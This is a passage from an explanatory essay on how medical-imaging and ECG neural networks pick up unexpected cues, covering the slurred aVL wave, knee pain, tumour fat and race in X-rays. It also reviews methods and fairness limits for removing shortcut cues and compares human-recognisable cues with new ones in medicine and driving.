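The model ranked American patients well, but the cut-off used in Sweden worked less well for them. When a reviewer asked how a hospital that didn't know its population's risks would decide whom to flag, Obermeyer and colleagues applied the Swedish cut-off, an absolute predicted risk of about 4%, to the American ECGs. It flagged 22.6% of them instead of 1.8%. The flagged group was at high risk, since 10.9% of these ECGs preceded a dangerous arrhythmia, but few hospitals could follow up more than a fifth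 of everyone who has an ECG.

Another reviewer found it odd that the model predicted arrhythmias better in the United States (an AUC of 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), where it was trained. The researchers gave two explanations. The first is that American patients vary more in how sick they are, which makes them easier to rank, and the model's predictions were indeed far more spread out for them. The second is that American hospitals earn more when they document these arrhythmias, so their records may be more complete. The researchers could not check the second because the Swedish records contained almost no data on heart monitoring outside hospital.

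The Taiwanese test was much smaller, with 4,107 ECGs from people who had sought emergency care, fewer than 100 of which came before a cardiac arrest. The first reviewer thought both foreign populations were so unlike the Swedish one that the results might belong in a supplement or be left out entirely. The researchers kept them in the paper because every definition of sudden cardiac death has flaws, and those flaws differ across the three datasets. This seems right, because we would not expect a model that had only learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates to predict heart rhythms recorded in California.

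A model could also do well in all three countries by recognising people who are old or ill. The researchers checked this by testing how well the model predicted cardiac arrests that began with an arrhythmia and arrests that had other causes. A detector of general ill health should predict both. In the reviewed version, the AUC was 0.769 for arrests that began with an arrhythmia and 0.585 for the others, so the model responds mostly to something specific to arrhythmia.

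The second reviewer was still concerned that the model might have been picking up deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. In the riskiest Swedish patients, recorded arrhythmias made up a shrinking share of the events the model predicted, and deaths a growing one. The researchers replied that a patient who dies suddenly at home never has the arrhythmia recorded, and they showed in a simulation that a drop of about 10% in testing among the riskiest patients would produce the same pattern. The simulation shows only that this explanation is possible, and the researchers agreed to mention both explanations in the paper.

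There is also some evidence that defibrillators help the people the model flags. According to Patient Care Online, flagged patients who already had one were 54.4% less likely to die of sudden cardiac death than expected. But doctors had chosen who received a defibrillator, and the second reviewer noticed that the devices appeared to increase sudden deaths in part of the analysis. The researchers explained that doctors give defibrillators to the patients they most expect to die suddenly, often for reasons that neither the ECG nor LVEF captures. To check their estimate, they applied the same analysis to patients with reduced LVEF and found an effect close to that in randomised trials. This makes the estimate more believable, but only a randomised trial of flagged patients could confirm it.

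### The slurred wave in lead aVL

All of the evidence so far concerns the network's risk score. To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers trained a generative model to gradually change real low-risk ECGs into counterfactual ones that the network scored as high risk.

A standard ECG records each heartbeat from twelve angles, called *leads*. As the electrical signal spreads through the main pumping chambers, it often produces a tall spike, the R wave. Many of the generated changes were familiar to cardiologists, such as a shift in the overall direction of the signal (*axis deviation*). But one change, a slurring of the last part of the R wave in lead aVL, was new to the medical literature. Lead aVL records the heart from the direction of the left shoulder. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* quotes the researchers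 as calling the change a "slurred downstroke".

The researchers then turned the slur into something that anyone can calculate. If $v_t$ is the voltage at moment $t$, the first difference is the change to the next moment, and the second difference is the change in that change:

$$d_t = v_{t+1} - v_t, \qquad d'_t = d_{t+1} - d_t.$$

Smaller differences between successive values indicate more slurring. For example, the largest step is 6 in a clean stroke that falls from 10 to 4 to 0 (in arbitrary units), but only 3 in a slurred stroke that falls from 10 to 7 to 4 to 2 to 0.

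The first reviewer called the finding "striking and almost startling" and asked how one lead out of twelve could matter so much. The reviewer also asked whether the change in aVL was consistent when the team repeated the experiment, and how well the model would do with each lead alone. The researchers had rerun the generative model several times, and aVL had changed most conspicuously each time. They then calculated the differences in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on a single lead. The table shows some of the results. In this test, sudden cardiac death followed about 0.5% of all ECGs within a year.

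| What the prediction used | AUC | Sudden cardiac death within a year, riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Lead V5 alone | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| Lead aVL alone | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Lead III alone | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |

Lead aVL, where the sign was most visible, was one of the less informative leads. Eight of the other eleven leads gave a higher AUC, and only lead III was worse than aVL at identifying the riskiest patients. The differences worked about as well in most other leads as in aVL. The researchers wrote that this challenged their earlier belief. A counterfactual image or waveform shows people where a change is easiest to see, which may not be where most of the predictive information is.

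They suggest that the slur reflects a process spread throughout the heart muscle. That may be true, but the slur's appearance across leads is weak evidence for it. All twelve leads record the same heartbeat, and the six limb leads, including aVL, can be calculated from just two measurements, so information in one lead usually appears in others. Magnetic resonance scans of some high-risk patients offer more direct support because they showed subtle, widespread scarring, which could disrupt the signal. However, Scientific American reports that the link is preliminary and that nobody has confirmed it with tissue samples.

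The second reviewer asked whether the slur was just a proxy for a known sign, since it tends to occur with axis deviation and with a block in one branch of the heart's electrical system. The researchers fitted a regression that included axis, heart rate and the usual ECG intervals. A fall of one standard deviation in aVL's first difference went with a rise of about 0.10 percentage points in the annual risk of sudden cardiac death, compared with 0.08 for the same change in axis. They concluded that the slur adds about as much independent information as axis does. The figures support this for the first difference, but the second difference in aVL had a statistically significant association only with dangerous arrhythmias, not with sudden cardiac death.

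Other groups cannot easily check the full model because the researchers published their code but not the trained weights. They were unsure how European privacy law would apply, and the same reviewer said it was disappointing that the weights were withheld. But any hospital with stored ECGs and death records can calculate the differences and test the slur.

### Knee pain that standard grading misses

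Obermeyer also worked on an earlier study, published in 2021, that used a neural network to search knee X-rays for causes of pain. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, in which a joint gradually breaks down, on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The grade predicts pain poorly. Some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays feel a lot. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, so many researchers had looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

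The grade itself might be the problem, since it was developed decades ago in white British populations. The team therefore trained a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of what radiologists saw, using X-rays from 2,877 people, and tested it on another 1,295. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

To see whether this helped with the racial gap, they fitted the equation

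$$\text{pain} = a + b \cdot \text{group} + c \cdot \text{severity},$$

where $b$ is the difference in pain between Black patients and others whose knees look equally severe. On a 100-point scale, the gap was 10.6 points before any adjustment. It fell to 9.7 with the standard grade as the measure of severity and to 6.1 with the network's score. The network's score therefore accounted for 43% of the gap and the standard grade for 9%.

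The team tested other explanations for this result. Sorting the network's score into five levels, to match the standard grade, made little difference. When the team added 19 features that radiologists record, the score's relation to pain did not weaken, so the network was not just giving new weights to known signs. The score also predicted pain within each racial and income group, and it still outperformed the standard grade when the team trained the network on data from four recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth. In that test, the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade.

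It is harder to exclude the possibility that the severity score partly encodes race, which networks can recognise in X-rays. Such a score would shrink $b$ even if nothing in the knee explained the pain. The score's success within racial groups shows that it does more than encode race, but encoding race could still account for part of the 43%.

The best evidence on whether the network treated signs of race as signs of pain comes from an experiment the team ran for another purpose. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could hardly have learned to do this, yet it still accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The team attributed the difference to diverse data, which is plausible, though some of it could also come from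 signs of race.

The finding could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The team estimated that if surgeons used the network's score instead, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%, though it acknowledged that this estimate was speculative. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. Its heatmaps highlighted the joint space and the area around it, where a radiologist would look anyway.

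Later work has not settled whether knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade misses. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) predicted pain from the X-rays of 17,157 patients at Emory University, with an average error of about two points on a 0-to-10 scale. They did not report how well the grade would have predicted pain, so their result does not answer the question.

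### A tumour feature that people and a network both found

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Survival Prediction for Colorectal Cancer using Deep Learning*, trained a model to predict how long patients would survive from ordinary stained slides of their tumours. To learn what the model relied on, they grouped small patches of the slides by visual similarity and checked which groups were associated with high predicted risk. The highest-risk group showed tumour cells next to fat, a pattern they named the *tumour adipose feature*.

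In a follow-up study, pathologists learned to score this cue without the model, and their scores predicted survival. It is one of the few machine-discovered cues that people can now assess with a microscope.

The cue also had an unplanned test in the same year, when another group of pathologists described a very similar sign that they had found by eye and called SARIFA. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* defines it as direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells, with none of the usual supporting tissue or inflammation between them. In stomach and bowel cancer, a tumour counts as positive if at least five of its cells touch fat in this way. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) compares the two signs and concludes that they point to the same interaction between tumour and fat.

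Buckner suggested telling real patterns from artefacts by checking whether very different methods find the same feature. A neural network and a pathologist at a microscope are two such methods. A scanner mark or a quirk of one laboratory's staining might have misled the network, but it would not have led other people, looking at other slides, to the same feature. The people who compared the network's feature with SARIFA describe the two as similar rather than identical. They include SARIFA's discoverers, who have an interest in the match.

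Nobody is sure why the sign predicts survival. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that the fat may reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, that fat cells may help the tumour grow, or that the sign may just mark a tumour with an irregular, invasive edge. They also warn that differences in treatment could have affected who survived. Later work has linked SARIFA to changes in how tumours use fat and in the immune response, which somewhat favours the idea that fat cells help the tumour grow.

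### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph of the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had no reliable way to do this. Doctors don't need the test, since they already know their patients' sex, but the result attracted attention because it showed that a closely studied type of medical image contained information that specialists had missed.

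Differences between scanners or hospitals are a less likely explanation here than in the pneumonia studies, because the same clinics photograph men and women with the same cameras. But the cue does not transfer perfectly between datasets. In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues trained a network on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It identified sex correctly in 86.5% of cases there and in 78.6% of a small set from an eye hospital. In the hospital set, it was correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes but 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision.

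The network may therefore use the fovea. Other possible explanations are that diseased eyes produce poorer photographs, or that disease changes the retina in ways that were rare in the network's training data. In any case, the result narrows down where to look but does not identify a specific feature, so an eye doctor still could not use it to check the network's answer.

### Race in X-rays

*Reading Race* found that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. A fuller version, published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author, tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each reached 0.61. Networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from several parts of the body. Filtering out the coarse or fine detail did not remove the signal, and networks could still identify race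 in some images so degraded that a person could not tell they were X-rays.

These tests rule out several simple explanations, but they do not show that the cue is anatomical. A signal that remains after almost any filter and appears in almost every region of the body might equally come from how staff took and processed the image.

William Lotter tested this possibility in 2024 by using software to change the contrast and field of view of existing chest X-rays, which imitates different machine settings while leaving the patient the same. These changes shifted the race predictions. The predictions also varied with the type of view, such as whether staff had used a portable machine, and in the original collections these practices differed between racial groups. When Lotter set separate decision thresholds for different views in a disease-detection model, without using information about race,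 it reduced the model's tendency to miss disease more often in some groups.

This is good evidence that acquisition settings are part of the cue, but it doesn't show that they are all of it, nor does Lotter claim that. Lotter's result also makes the networks' success at other hospitals weaker evidence for a biological explanation than it had seemed, because those hospitals may share the same differences in how they X-ray Black and white patients.

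### Why some cues gained acceptance

Accuracy does not explain which of these cues experts have accepted. Networks recognise sex and race with AUCs well above 0.9, but nobody can explain how. The slur in lead aVL impressed the reviewers most, although its AUC of 0.58 would be poor for a diagnostic model.

Acceptance also did not depend on knowing the biological cause. Scarring is still only a hypothesized cause of the slurred wave, and the tumour fat has several competing explanations.

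People can measure both the slur and the tumour fat without a network. Other researchers could therefore put the slur into a regression beside axis deviation to see whether it added anything, or ask pathologists who had never used the model to score tumour fat on new patients. Only the network can produce the knee score, so every test of that cue also tests whatever else the network has learned. The same is true of many models that estimate future disease, including those that predict breast cancer from mammograms.

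The accepted cues had also been tested in ways that could have supported a rival explanation. The ECG model did not predict the other cardiac arrests, as it would have if it had merely detected frail patients. For race, the rival explanation was acquisition settings, which proved partly correct. The knee study falls in between, because its network passed many such tests, but the possibility that it used signs of race has not been fully ruled out.

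Accepting the slur does not mean accepting the model that led to it. In the reviewed version, the model's riskiest group had a 6.1% chance of sudden cardiac death within a year, compared with at most 1.6% when patients were ranked by the slur alone. Some of the difference comes from signs that cardiologists already knew, but much of it may come from patterns that nobody has described. A doctor who acts on the model's score would be relying on any such patterns without being able to see them, based on how well they predicted deaths and arrhythmias in three countries.

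Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Obermeyer does not recommend implanting one based on the score either. He suggests using the score to decide who should have further tests, such as an ultrasound. In the reviewed version, more than half of the flagged group had no record of having had one.

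## Can an unwanted cue be removed, and at what cost?

A developer who finds that a model relies on a hospital's staining or a patient's sex will usually want to keep the model and remove the cue. There are many methods for this, but most work only if someone has already identified the cue, and some also remove useful information.

### Changing the data or the weight of each case

The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. In the scanner mark example, 500 of the 1,000 patients at the training hospital have the disease. The mark appears on the images of 475 patients with the disease and 25 without it. The exceptions are these 25 healthy patients and the 25 patients who have the disease but no mark. If the developer includes each exception 19 times, the mark becomes equally common with and without the disease, so using it no longer helps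 a network's predictions. A network that relies on the lesion instead of the mark is more accurate at the new hospital but somewhat less accurate at the old one, where the mark was informative.

Rebalancing requires a record of which training images contain the cue. The network also trains on the same few exceptions repeatedly, so it may memorise them. Collecting new examples avoids this but costs more.

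*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) changes the aim of training instead. The developer sorts the images into groups, such as sick patients without the mark, and the procedure gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Delzer and Bender explain that a large network can memorise a small group while still relying on the shortcut, so Group DRO needs strong limits on the network's weights. It also needs cue labels for every training and validation image. A related method, Just Train Twice, needs no cue labels for the training images. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong, assuming that these are mostly exceptions to the shortcut.

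Retraining only the last layer takes less work. The developer freezes the rest of the network and refits that layer on a small set of images in which the cue and the answer are unrelated. Only this set needs cue labels. The method assumes that the network has learned to detect both the lesion and the mark, and that only its final layer gives the mark too much weight. It cannot help if the network never learned to detect the lesion.

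### Restricting what the model can use

Other methods penalise a network during training if its attribution maps highlight regions that an expert has marked as irrelevant. The expert has to know where the cue is, so this works better for a metal token than for a pink tint.

A *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a list of named concepts, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and then bases its decision on those predictions alone. A doctor can correct a concept that the model got wrong. Developers can use this method without knowing what the shortcut is, but they must identify every cue worth keeping and label images for it. A model of knee pain limited to the signs that radiologists record would lose any other cues the pain network found. The model can also use a shortcut to predict a concept, for example by judging heart size partly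 from the hospital's token.

Developers can also erase a cue from the network's internal values $a$. They find the cue's direction $v$ (of length 1), as in a concept probe, and then give every image the same value along it:

$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\,v,$$

where $z$ is a fixed reference point. They usually have to retrain the later layers, because the network now treats every image as if it had the same cue and tends to give them all the same answer. A gentler version leaves the values alone and adds a penalty to the loss for sensitivity to changes along $v$. Both versions need examples with and without the cue. If $v$ is inaccurate, they may leave the cue in place or remove signs of disease. For everyday photographs, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduced a method that needs no new labels or retraining, but someone must still identify the unwanted feature first.

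Delzer and Bender tested several of these remedies on tissue slides from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. In one version, 98% of the healthy slides came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous slides from the other. In a second version, only the cancerous slides were linked to a hospital. Each version had 800 training images. A third test used images of ovarian follicles, whose size is naturally linked to maturity but is not a valid way to judge it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of cue and correct answer.

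| Remedy | Slides, both classes linked to a hospital | Slides, only cancer linked | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Erasing the cue's direction | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Penalising sensitivity to it | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Adding counterfactual images | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

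The last method needs no cue labels. A generative model alters each image until the network changes its answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. In this study, a second network trained on balanced data served as the expert.

No remedy was best in every case, and the sensitivity penalty fell from first to last when the link between hospital and diagnosis changed. Last-layer retraining nearly matched the best method on the follicles, where it had 372 balanced images, but it had only 32 for the slides. Phuntsho and colleagues likewise found no consistent ranking among ways of adapting medical foundation models. Developers therefore have to test remedies on their own task.

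### Separating the disease from the patient's sex

In February 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared rebalancing with methods that separate the disease from the cue inside the network. Most of these methods summarise each image in two short lists of numbers, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the cue. They train the network to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2),$$

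where $D$ measures how much the two lists depend on each other and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One possible $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if the lists are independent. Another is mutual information, which a further network has to estimate. The *adversarial* method uses a single list. A second classifier learns to predict the cue from it, while training pushes the main network to make that prediction fail.

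The researchers used stroke thickness as the cue in handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, and an artificial image filter in retinal scans showing drusen (small deposits under the retina). Each cue agreed with the correct answer in 95% of training images, and the hardest test reversed this link.

| Method | Fluid, usual test (AUC) | Fluid, link reversed (AUC) | Sex predicted from disease values | Drusen, link reversed (AUC) |
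|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |

The researchers conclude that rebalancing combined with separation works better than rebalancing alone. The advantage is clear on the retinal scans, but on the chest X-rays the difference was 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The rebalanced X-ray network still encoded sex, yet it detected fluid about as well as the networks that had almost erased it. Once sex no longer helped predict fluid in the training data, erasing it from the network brought little further benefit.

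Distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data. This is probably because sex and disease agree in 95% of images, so anything that reveals the disease also reveals sex, and the penalty makes the network less likely to learn either. That cannot be the whole explanation, because mutual information worked without rebalancing. However, training with mutual information took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

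Every method in the benchmark requires a label for the cue, and each experiment dealt with only one cue. The researchers repeat a warning from DeGrave and colleagues that a network may start relying on another shortcut once the first is removed.

### Learning from a small clean dataset

Labelling a cue in every training image is expensive, and people may disagree about which images contain it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) instead train a "specialist teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then train a student network on the larger, biased set. Small classifiers attached to the layers of both networks show what each network would diagnose at that depth. The student's loss includes a penalty for differing from the teacher.

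The team planted shortcuts in 2,914 chest X-rays used to detect a collapsed lung and in 1,120 images of skin lesions. The shortcut was either faint noise or a small square, and it matched the diagnosis perfectly in the student's training images. The teacher learned from a clean 20% of the data. The table shows AUCs for the chest X-rays when the shortcut was a square in a fixed position.

| Network | Square equally common in both classes | Another hospital, no square |
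|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on biased images | 0.533 | 0.548 |
| Student with a specialist teacher | 0.747 | 0.759 |
| Ordinary training on clean images | 0.755 | 0.737 |

The student scored 0.747, nearly matching a network trained entirely on clean images. Its score fell to 0.640 when the team matched only the two networks' final outputs. Guidance at several depths may help because shortcuts take effect at different depths. Networks that relied on noise became overconfident in their earliest layers, while those that relied on a square became overconfident in later layers.

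The team also measured how much detection rates differed between patients for whom the cue agreed with the diagnosis and those for whom it did not. When the cue was a fixed square that matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, the difference was 98 percentage points for Group DRO and 9 for the student. Group DRO was at a disadvantage because it had no clean dataset and the team did not tune it for these data. The main comparisons also leave out the teacher, so they do not show how much better the student was than a network trained only on the clean images.

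A teacher trained on just 56 skin images substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. But the images had to be clean. On the chest X-rays, performance suffered when noise or a square in a fixed position appeared in just 5% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs, although a square in varying positions did little harm even at 15%. Boland and colleagues therefore advise curators to concentrate on the most obvious cues, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. A cue that nobody has noticed could remain in the teacher's data.

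### When the cue also affects the disease

Erasing age, unlike erasing a planted square, can remove evidence of disease. Boland and colleagues point out that methods that separate the cue from the disease assume the cue is irrelevant, which is not always true.

Suppose a disease affects 300 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger ones. If a model's answers contain no information about age, it must flag the same share of both groups. If it flags 20%, it misses at least 100 sick older patients and raises at least 100 false alarms among the younger ones. No other share gives fewer than 200 total errors. Even a perfect detector would violate this requirement, because it would flag 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones.

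A less drastic rule removes information about age only among patients with the same diagnosis. A perfect detector can satisfy this rule, but real images are often ambiguous, and a doctor may reasonably take a faint shadow more seriously in an older patient. A model that follows the rule cannot use age in this way. Brown and colleagues found that performance fell when they suppressed age.

Equal error rates have a drawback too. Suppose that 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are sick, and that a model detects 80% of sick patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones in both groups. Of the patients it flags, 77% of the older ones would be sick but only 47% of the younger ones. A doctor who did not know this would trust a positive result too much in younger patients.

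### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such corrections carry over to other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. They measured fairness mainly by whether a model missed disease more often in one group than in another.

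At the original hospital, ordinary training left a gap of 20 percentage points in the rate of missed enlarged hearts between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial training closed this gap with little change in the overall AUC. But when the task was recognising X-rays with no disease, models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger gaps between groups in calibration, the accuracy of their predicted probabilities (for age, the two gaps had a correlation of −0.85). Developers could easily overlook this, since Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of 705 studies.

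The team then tested the models on X-rays from other collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive (below 0.5) in three. It was 0.98 for fairness by age in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for fairness by sex and race combined in detecting a collapsed lung. With that negative correlation, choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

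The models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This gives developers a reason to erase that information even if rebalancing has already made a model fair where it was trained, though erasing it may also remove useful signal. The student model trained by Boland and colleagues kept its accuracy at a second hospital, but that test used a planted square as the cue and did not compare patient groups.

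A hospital that adopts a model therefore needs to recheck the model's fairness. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a system that moves from a children's hospital to a general one. The new hospital often has no expert labels for its own images, so it cannot count how many cases the model misses in each group.

### Keeping the cue but relearning what it means

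Unlabelled images are much easier to obtain than labelled ones. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) uses them so that a model can keep an unstable cue instead of discarding it. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses a stable cue to learn how the unstable one relates to the label in each new setting.

Suppose that a third hospital sends its healthier patients to the scanner that leaves the mark, so only 10% of marked images show disease. Half of all its patients are ill, and the lesion rule is still right 85% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. Nobody has labelled the images, but the developer can count how often the lesion rule flags a marked image, which is 22% of the time. Some of these flags are mistakes. If $\hat{Y}$ is the lesion rule's answer, $Y$ the truth, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ the rule's accuracy on healthy and sick patients,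 then

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{mark}) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{mark}) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1} = \frac{0.22 - 0.15}{0.70} = 0.10.$$

The developer now knows that the mark indicates health at this hospital. If its absence indicates disease just as reliably, combining the mark with the lesion gives 90% accuracy, compared with 85% for the lesion alone. A model that still treated the mark as a sign of disease would be right only 10% of the time.

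The calculation depends on three conditions:

- The lesion must keep the same relation to the disease everywhere.
- It must be at least somewhat informative at the new hospital. A weak stable cue is enough in principle, but it requires more images.
- Among patients with the same diagnosis, the lesion and the mark must be independent. If the scanner that leaves the mark also blurs lesions, the lesion rule makes more mistakes on marked images and the estimate is wrong.

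The team tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the answer in training but had the opposite meaning in the test. Ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy, and a network that used only stable cues reached 70.6%. Relearning the meaning of the colours raised accuracy to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained with labels from the test setting. The gains were smaller on more realistic images. For networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, accuracy on sketches rose from 69.7% to 71.8%.

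On tissue slides from five hospitals, the method did about as well as the alternatives once the researchers had tuned them all, so its advantage in medicine remains unproven. The method needs a stable cue with accurate probabilities, which Eastwood and colleagues consider perhaps the greatest obstacle in practice. A developer who cannot tell which of a model's cues are stable has no reliable starting point.

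## When should a system be held to human cues, and when may it use new ones?

A developer who cannot tell which of a model's cues are stable could restrict the model to cues that people already use. That policy would have kept the metal token out of the pneumonia model, but also ruled out the slurred wave in the ECG. A looser policy would allow any cue that people can recognise and check once someone points it out. The loosest would allow any cue that passes enough tests, even if nobody can name it. Most of the debate about "black boxes" concerns whether people must be able to check a cue, not whether they must already have used it.

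### Why keep to human cues?

Human cues on the road are stable partly because road authorities maintain them. They design signs, signals and lane markings for human eyes, and they replace a sign when drivers can no longer read it. Nobody maintains the patterns that drivers cannot see. If a supplier changed the reflective film on new signs, a network that had learned to recognise the old film might miss signs that look normal to drivers.

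Medicine has far fewer cues that were designed for people to read. Doctors measure the heart's width on an X-ray because it is easy to see, even though it is a poor guide to enlargement.

The better argument for human cues in medicine is that doctors know things about them that the data leave out. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the people most in need of care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had also received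 intensive care. A doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would have known something was wrong.

Engineers who supervise a driving system need recognisable cues for a similar reason. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light in bad weather, or it may have detected the light but wrongly treated it as meant for other traffic. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* that developers must be able to tell such failures apart, because this helps them improve and verify the system. They worked at Wayve, a London company that builds learned driving systems, so the demand is not limited to sceptics of machine learning.

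### What human cues leave out

A model that learns to copy people also learns their limits. A network trained to reproduce the standard grade for knee osteoarthritis, for example, would be unlikely to learn signs of pain that the grade misses. Hawke and colleagues expect the same problem in driving, where a system that learns from human drivers may struggle to outperform them.

Researchers can test a cue against outcomes instead of human labels. They can check whether it predicts deaths, or whether a person really was behind the bus, without anyone recognising the cue first. This is easier in driving, where the outcome is often known within seconds, whereas the ECG researchers had to follow patients for a year. Outcomes can also mislead, as in the pneumonia records, where deaths depended on who had received intensive care.

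New cues may also fail at different times from human cues. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) gives the example of exhaust fumes on a cold day, which can appear solid to lidar while a camera image shows that they are not. A system with both sensors can correct an error that either would make alone.

### How much do different errors help?

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 object in 1,000, and a car overlooks an object only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance that the car overlooks an object is $0.001 \times 0.001$, or one in a million.

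Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as fog, which makes both fail together. If $p$ is each detector's miss rate and $\beta$ the share of misses with a common cause, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081.$$

That is about 101 objects in a million, a hundred times as many as before, and nearly all of them come from the common cause.

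| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects that both detectors miss, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

Even with a shared portion of 10%, the second detector is well worth having, since one detector alone would miss 1,000 objects in a million. But an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate joint misses by a factor of 100. Cutting the shared portion from 10% to 1% helps about as much as making both detectors ten times as accurate. Either change would leave about 10 joint misses in a million.

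Using a different cue does not guarantee independent errors. Two networks that look for different patterns in the same camera image will both fail when mud covers the lens, and two networks trained on the same labels can both inherit a labeller's oversight. Only counting joint misses can show whether the errors are independent. This is easier than it sounds if a common cause accounts for many of the misses. If each network missed 30 of 30,000 objects, an engineer would expect three joint misses if a tenth of the misses were shared, and almost certainly none if they were independent. The count needs a third source of information to confirm that the missed objects were there.

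*Error consistency* measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same cases, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected from independent errors, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the example with a 10% common cause, joint misses increase a hundredfold, but $\kappa$ is only 0.10, which looks close to independence on a scale where 1 means identical errors. A low $\kappa$ is therefore poor reassurance for very reliable detectors.

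Salay and Czarnecki want high error consistency between a machine and a person, as evidence that the machine follows a similar strategy. Humanlike errors are also easier for a supervisor to foresee. But an engineer who wants a backup needs low error consistency, because a second detector that repeats the first one's errors adds nothing. Salay and Czarnecki partly allow for this by saying that designers should copy people only where people get the answer right.

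A second detector also adds false alarms if the car reacts whenever either detector reports something. Two detectors that each raise 1 false alarm per 1,000 empty scenes will together raise almost 2, unless their false alarms coincide.

### Must people be able to follow the model?

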